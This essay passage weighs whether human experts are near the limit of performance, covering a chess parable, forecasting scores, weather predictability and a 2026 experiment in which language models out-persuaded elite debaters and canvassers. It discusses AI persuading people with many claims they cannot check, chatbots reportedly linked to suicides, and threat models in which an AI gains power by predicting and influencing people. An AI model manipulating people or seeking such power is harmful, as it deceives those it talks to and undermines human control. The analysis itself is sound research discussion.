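In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman, a member of a small-town chess club, makes a similar mistake. He believes that he belongs to the "top tier" of players. He thinks that everyone in this tier has learned all the important ideas, such as how to attack two pieces at once, and that they differ only in style, speed and luck. He avoids playing Mr. Neumann, who usually beats him.

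An International Master, Mr. Assi, visits the town, and Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. A young woman called Tessa points out that International Masters have ratings of at least 2400. By the Elo formula, a 40% chance against a player rated 2400 implies a rating of about 2330, far above Humman's level. She offers him a bet at odds that are very good by his own estimate, but he refuses.

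Assi beats Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman decides luck settled the game, because he did not see that he was losing until near the end. He offers to team up with Assi so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Assi replies that in a world as small as chess, one player can simply be better than another. Humman eventually admits that Assi is faster, but cannot imagine how Assi's moves could be better, because Assi used no ideas that Humman did not already know.

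His mistake is understandable because people often need skill to recognize it in others. A player who could see why each of Assi's moves was better would already be a stronger player. Go professionals had the same difficulty when they judged AlphaGo's moves by the territory they could see. Being unable to imagine better play is therefore weak evidence that nobody can play better.

Humman also argues that a single number cannot describe a player's ability, because different players are better at different tactics. Tessa agrees that ability is complicated, but replies that Elo ratings still predict results. If one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. A stronger player only has to choose a better move in most of the positions that come up, not in every position.

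The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that people make this mistake, although the history of Go suggests that experts can. It is also mainly about a weak player who ignores stronger people, which is a separate issue from how much better than the best human it is possible to play. Humman could have learned that he was wrong by looking up Assi's rating or playing Neumann again, but before strong machines existed, a world champion had no stronger player to compare himself with.

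Someone who sees nothing left to learn can also be right. A careful tic-tac-toe player who used Humman's arguments would be right that nobody could do better with legal moves alone, and Tinsley would have been nearly right about checkers. The parable gives no way to tell these cases from Humman's without studying the game itself.

Later in the story, Humman claims that no mind could be much smarter than a human's. Tessa answers that human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a machine could be as large as a building and use far more power. This is a reason to think machines could become much better thinkers than people, but how much better thinking would help depends on the task.

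## Forecasting and persuasion, where a limit has been claimed but not proved

When machines surpassed people at chess and Go, they showed that the human champions had been far from perfect play. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave machines so much room to outdo people. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. It predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

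Nobody knows the optimum for either task, so the predictions are based on an argument about what the tasks are like. AI has since beaten expert persuaders in experiments, though not at exactly the task Narayanan and Kapoor named.

### The argument for a nearby limit

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limit to irreducible error. They think that elections and other people's decisions are partly random, and that trained people already avoid most of the mistakes that can be avoided. Their claim is about trained people who can work in teams and use simple automated tools, so a machine that beats an untrained person does not refute it.

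In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect AI to gain the decisive advantage in forecasting that it has in chess. A chess engine gains its advantage by calculating much faster than a person can. Forecasting, they argue, takes relatively little calculation. Better data and training can improve forecasts a great deal, but a well-trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the data it has.

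They also say that the irreducible error is not fixed. Better polling would help everyone forecast elections, just as more presses raise the best possible success rate in the button game. Their claim is therefore about how well people use the evidence they have.

It matters which tools the people may use. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor count people together with the AI they use, so any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. On that definition, a machine could never pull far ahead. The two predictions avoid this problem only if the tools stay simple. If a team copied its forecasts from an advanced AI system, it would match the system, but this wouldn't show how close people are to the optimum.

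### Why forecasting scores do not reveal the optimum

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if not.

Suppose the available evidence really does give the candidate a 70% chance. An ideal forecaster would say 70% and would score, on average,

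0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Someone who said 60% would average 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

A better forecaster could remove the second part but can't reduce the first. Nobody knows *p* for a real election, so nobody can tell how much of a forecaster's score comes from each part. An average score of 0.10 could come from a perfect forecaster, with no room to improve, answering questions whose true chances are all about 11%. It could also come from a poor forecaster whose probabilities are all about 32 points off on questions that the evidence completely settles, and who could therefore cut the score to zero.

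Forecasters can check whether the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but passing this check does not prove that they have reached the limit of accuracy either. Suppose governing parties win 60% of elections. Someone who knows only that and says 60% every time will pass, but someone who also reads the polls can forecast more accurately.

A contest can show that a forecaster has room to improve if someone else does consistently better on the same questions. It cannot show that there is no room to improve, because all the contestants may be missing the same things. Even a real difference takes many questions to detect. In the example, the forecaster who says 70% is better than the one who says 60% by only 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about nine times as much. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after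 about 340 independent questions of this kind, which is more than the number of national elections in a year.

### AI against the best human forecasters

*AI is not normal technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, according to which language models have passed the median public forecaster but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. That gap equals about a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute's straight-line projection is that models will match superforecasters by mid-2027.

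Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. These figures do not support the essay's conclusion that events are already falsifying that prediction, because the best people were still ahead, and even a tie would fit the prediction.

The trend after a tie would be more informative. If superforecasters are close to the optimum, the models should stop improving soon after they catch up. If the models keep improving at the same rate on similar questions, the superforecasters must have been some way from the optimum. As with chess engines, this would become clear only some time after the machines took the lead. A fair test would also need to let the superforecasters work in teams and use simple tools, since the prediction allows for both.

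### What past improvement shows

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group also argues that there is no single human level. The most skilled person in a village is usually less skilled than the most skilled person in a city, and new methods help even the best people improve.

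Forecasting has improved in recent decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it systematically around 1985 and identified a small group of people who outperformed the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project suggests that someone looking for the limit would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor now point to teams with simple tools.

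This history is a good reason not to assume that the current leaders are at the limit. It does not show how much room for improvement remains, because forecasts would also keep improving as they approached a limit. Better methods, teamwork and tools produced much of the improvement, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how human ability grows. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, since the AI Futures Project thinks the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much" and finds a limit near the human level more plausible for forecasting than for energy generation.

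Its other argument is that it would be a coincidence if evolution had given people brains that could achieve the best possible Brier score, since our ancestors on the African savanna gained nothing from achieving it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never based their claim on biology. A modern forecasting team owes its ability to polls, records, training and computers, none of which its ancestors had. This answers the point about evolution, but a team with those tools could still fall well short of the optimum, so it would be a similar coincidence if the tools brought it close. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that teams do get close because forecasting takes little calculation, but nobody has measured how much forecasts would improve with more.

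*AI is not normal technology* gives protein folding as an example of a task where people had stopped improving before they were near the limit. They could predict the shapes of proteins with about 40% accuracy when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program reached about 90%. The example shows that a plateau is weak evidence of a limit. But a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, so there was good reason to think a better method could exist. With election forecasting, nobody knows how far today's evidence determines next year's result.

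The same essay compares Narayanan and Kapoor with people who doubted chess computers. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996, he said he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Levy misjudged how soon machines would catch up with the best people, which is a different mistake from thinking that the best people have almost no room to improve.

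### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence that performance can exceed human level is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Half of these conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or a leading language model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. As a baseline, other participants chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

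The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online survey panel to elite debaters. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued about the same ones. The top prize for each group of experts was £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in agreement compared with the baseline | AI's lead |
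|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

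AI shifted people's views about one and a half times as much as the debaters did before coaching. Among people who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their small improvement could have been due to chance. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated these figures separately for each experiment, so the first differs from the one in the table.

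The researchers found no sign that the averages hid anyone as persuasive as AI. They estimated an effect for each of the 275 people, and a second one for those who returned after coaching. Every estimate was below AI's. The highest, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points lower.

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

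AI did considerably better than trained people in the same setting, so those people were not near the optimum for this kind of conversation. These results don't establish what the optimum is, because a later model or a better strategy might beat AI's score.

### How much of the advantage was speed

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The models averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The models' lead over the coached debaters then disappeared.

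The researchers think that AI persuades better than people because it supplies more information. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for about 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants mostly could not tell when claims were false.

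These comparisons leave some doubt about the cause. The restriction changed message length and delay together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways. But the results from the restricted models give no evidence that AI argues better than the best people when both have the same number of words and amount of time.

The result resembles the Rubik's Cube, which people can solve in nearly as few moves as machines but far more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to outperform people on tasks where fast calculation gives a decisive advantage, and they argue that forecasting is not such a task. Persuading people by text appears to be one, at least when the persuader has to compose every message during the conversation.

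People with better tools might close some of the gap. The experiments disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers, which would let them send much more information in the same time.

AI's lead also shrinks when persuasion is measured months later. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. That left AI ahead by 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

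Someone who talks to AI every day might change their mind more than someone who has one conversation, but the experiments did not test this. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to a friend or doctor they trust, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they recruited.

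### Persuading people against their own interests

None of these experiments tested the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's opinion of a policy doesn't necessarily harm them. Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity costs money, but the amount is tiny and the donor may be glad to have given it. But the results weaken the general idea that trained persuaders are close to the limit, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction.

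People may resist much more strongly when they have something important to lose. AI's lead over human persuaders could then shrink because almost nobody gives in to any persuader, or grow because an AI can answer every objection quickly and without tiring. Researchers cannot ethically settle this by persuading people to seriously harm themselves. They could test milder cases, such as persuading someone to accept the smaller of two cash prizes, but the limit might differ when the stakes are higher.

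*AI is not normal technology* says that this prediction is being falsified too. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. It also notes reports that link chatbots to several suicides and to an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The experiment did not test whether AI could persuade people to act against their interests. In the reported cases, it is hard to tell how far a chatbot was the cause, and there is no comparison with what a trained person could do. People have also talked others into ruinous acts, so these cases alone cannot show that AI is better at it.

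### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Weather forecasting has a better-supported limit. Grace attributed it to chaos, which makes small differences in the atmosphere's starting state soon become large ones. The human forecasters she compared with AI already use satellites and supercomputers.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements would make the forecast useful for two more days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Progress would be slow, but in principle it could continue as long as the measurements kept improving.

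The traditional limit for day-to-day forecasts, about two weeks, rests on a further argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. Each improvement in detail therefore adds less time than the one before. In a simple model of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest feature that forecasters can measure adds about 63% as much time as the previous halving did. However many times they repeat this, the total can never exceed

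1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times what the first halving added. A more intelligent forecaster could not get past this limit either, if the model is right.

The real atmosphere is more complicated than the model, so two weeks is an estimate, not a proved limit. Some researchers have used machine-learning weather models to question that estimate. They adjusted the models' starting conditions using the weather that followed, and with these adjustments the models gave useful forecasts well beyond two weeks. But nobody can make these adjustments before the weather has happened, and they may partly compensate for errors in the models. Machine-learning models also tend to smooth out small disturbances, which can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

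The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can sometimes predict further ahead whether a season will be unusually warm or wet. Even if AI cannot predict any further ahead, it can produce forecasts much faster than conventional simulations and with much less computing power.

### Whether small advantages would be enough

Limits on forecasting and persuasion matter to Grace's wider argument because a machine trying to overpower people would probably have to predict and influence them. Grace describes a world in which AI has little room to do either better. In that world, people are not much easier to predict or manipulate than they are now, and schemes can be only slightly more complicated than today's before unforeseen events upset them. People soon learn to resist better advertisements, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers.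 She presents this as a possibility, not her best guess.

The persuasion experiments suggest that AI can influence people somewhat more than human experts can, at least briefly. They do not show how much influence an AI would need to gain power, or whether people would learn to resist it.

One objection to Grace is that AI could be dangerous even if it could do little better than humans at most tasks. It would need a large advantage only at the tasks that give it power, so tic-tac-toe and forks are weak evidence about the danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who generalizes from a few examples. But critics who make this objection have tended to assume that AI could outdo humans at the dangerous tasks, and have not estimated by how much.

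They also argue that competition keeps making people's goals harder to achieve. Suppose a political party uses AI to place its advertisements and wins an election. At the next election its opponents use AI as well, so winning takes a more capable system than before. People would therefore keep building stronger systems even after earlier ones had surpassed every human campaigner. This explains why demand for more capable AI might not run out, but it does not show that more capable AI is always possible. If there is a limit to how persuasive advertising can be, both parties may reach it and stay level.

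Grace's point that such contests are zero-sum is little comfort if the prize is control over the future, since an AI system could win that control without getting more out of it than people had. Much would depend on whether people had comparable AI on their side, as the defendants do in Grace's example.

Another objection likens Grace's argument to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done. On this view, her argument wrongly assumes that machines can only do the tasks people do now. A machine with no room left to improve at those tasks could take up new ones, as engineers did when they turned from burning fuel to splitting atoms. But her argument does not depend on a fixed list of tasks. It depends on how much room for improvement there is in whichever tasks turn out to matter, and the possibility of new tasks does not show that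 they offer much.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to become capable of improving itself within roughly two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and thinks the resulting systems would make most claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the machine, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In forecasting, for example, a system could not determine how people will vote if its evidence does not settle the answer, however it was redesigned.

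A system could still gather more evidence. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a system that could learn from them might know things about public opinion that no polling team knows. It could then forecast better than any team, even if both used their evidence perfectly. A system that talks to that many people could also change how they vote. The irreducible error of a forecaster who only watches an election does not limit what a participant can do.
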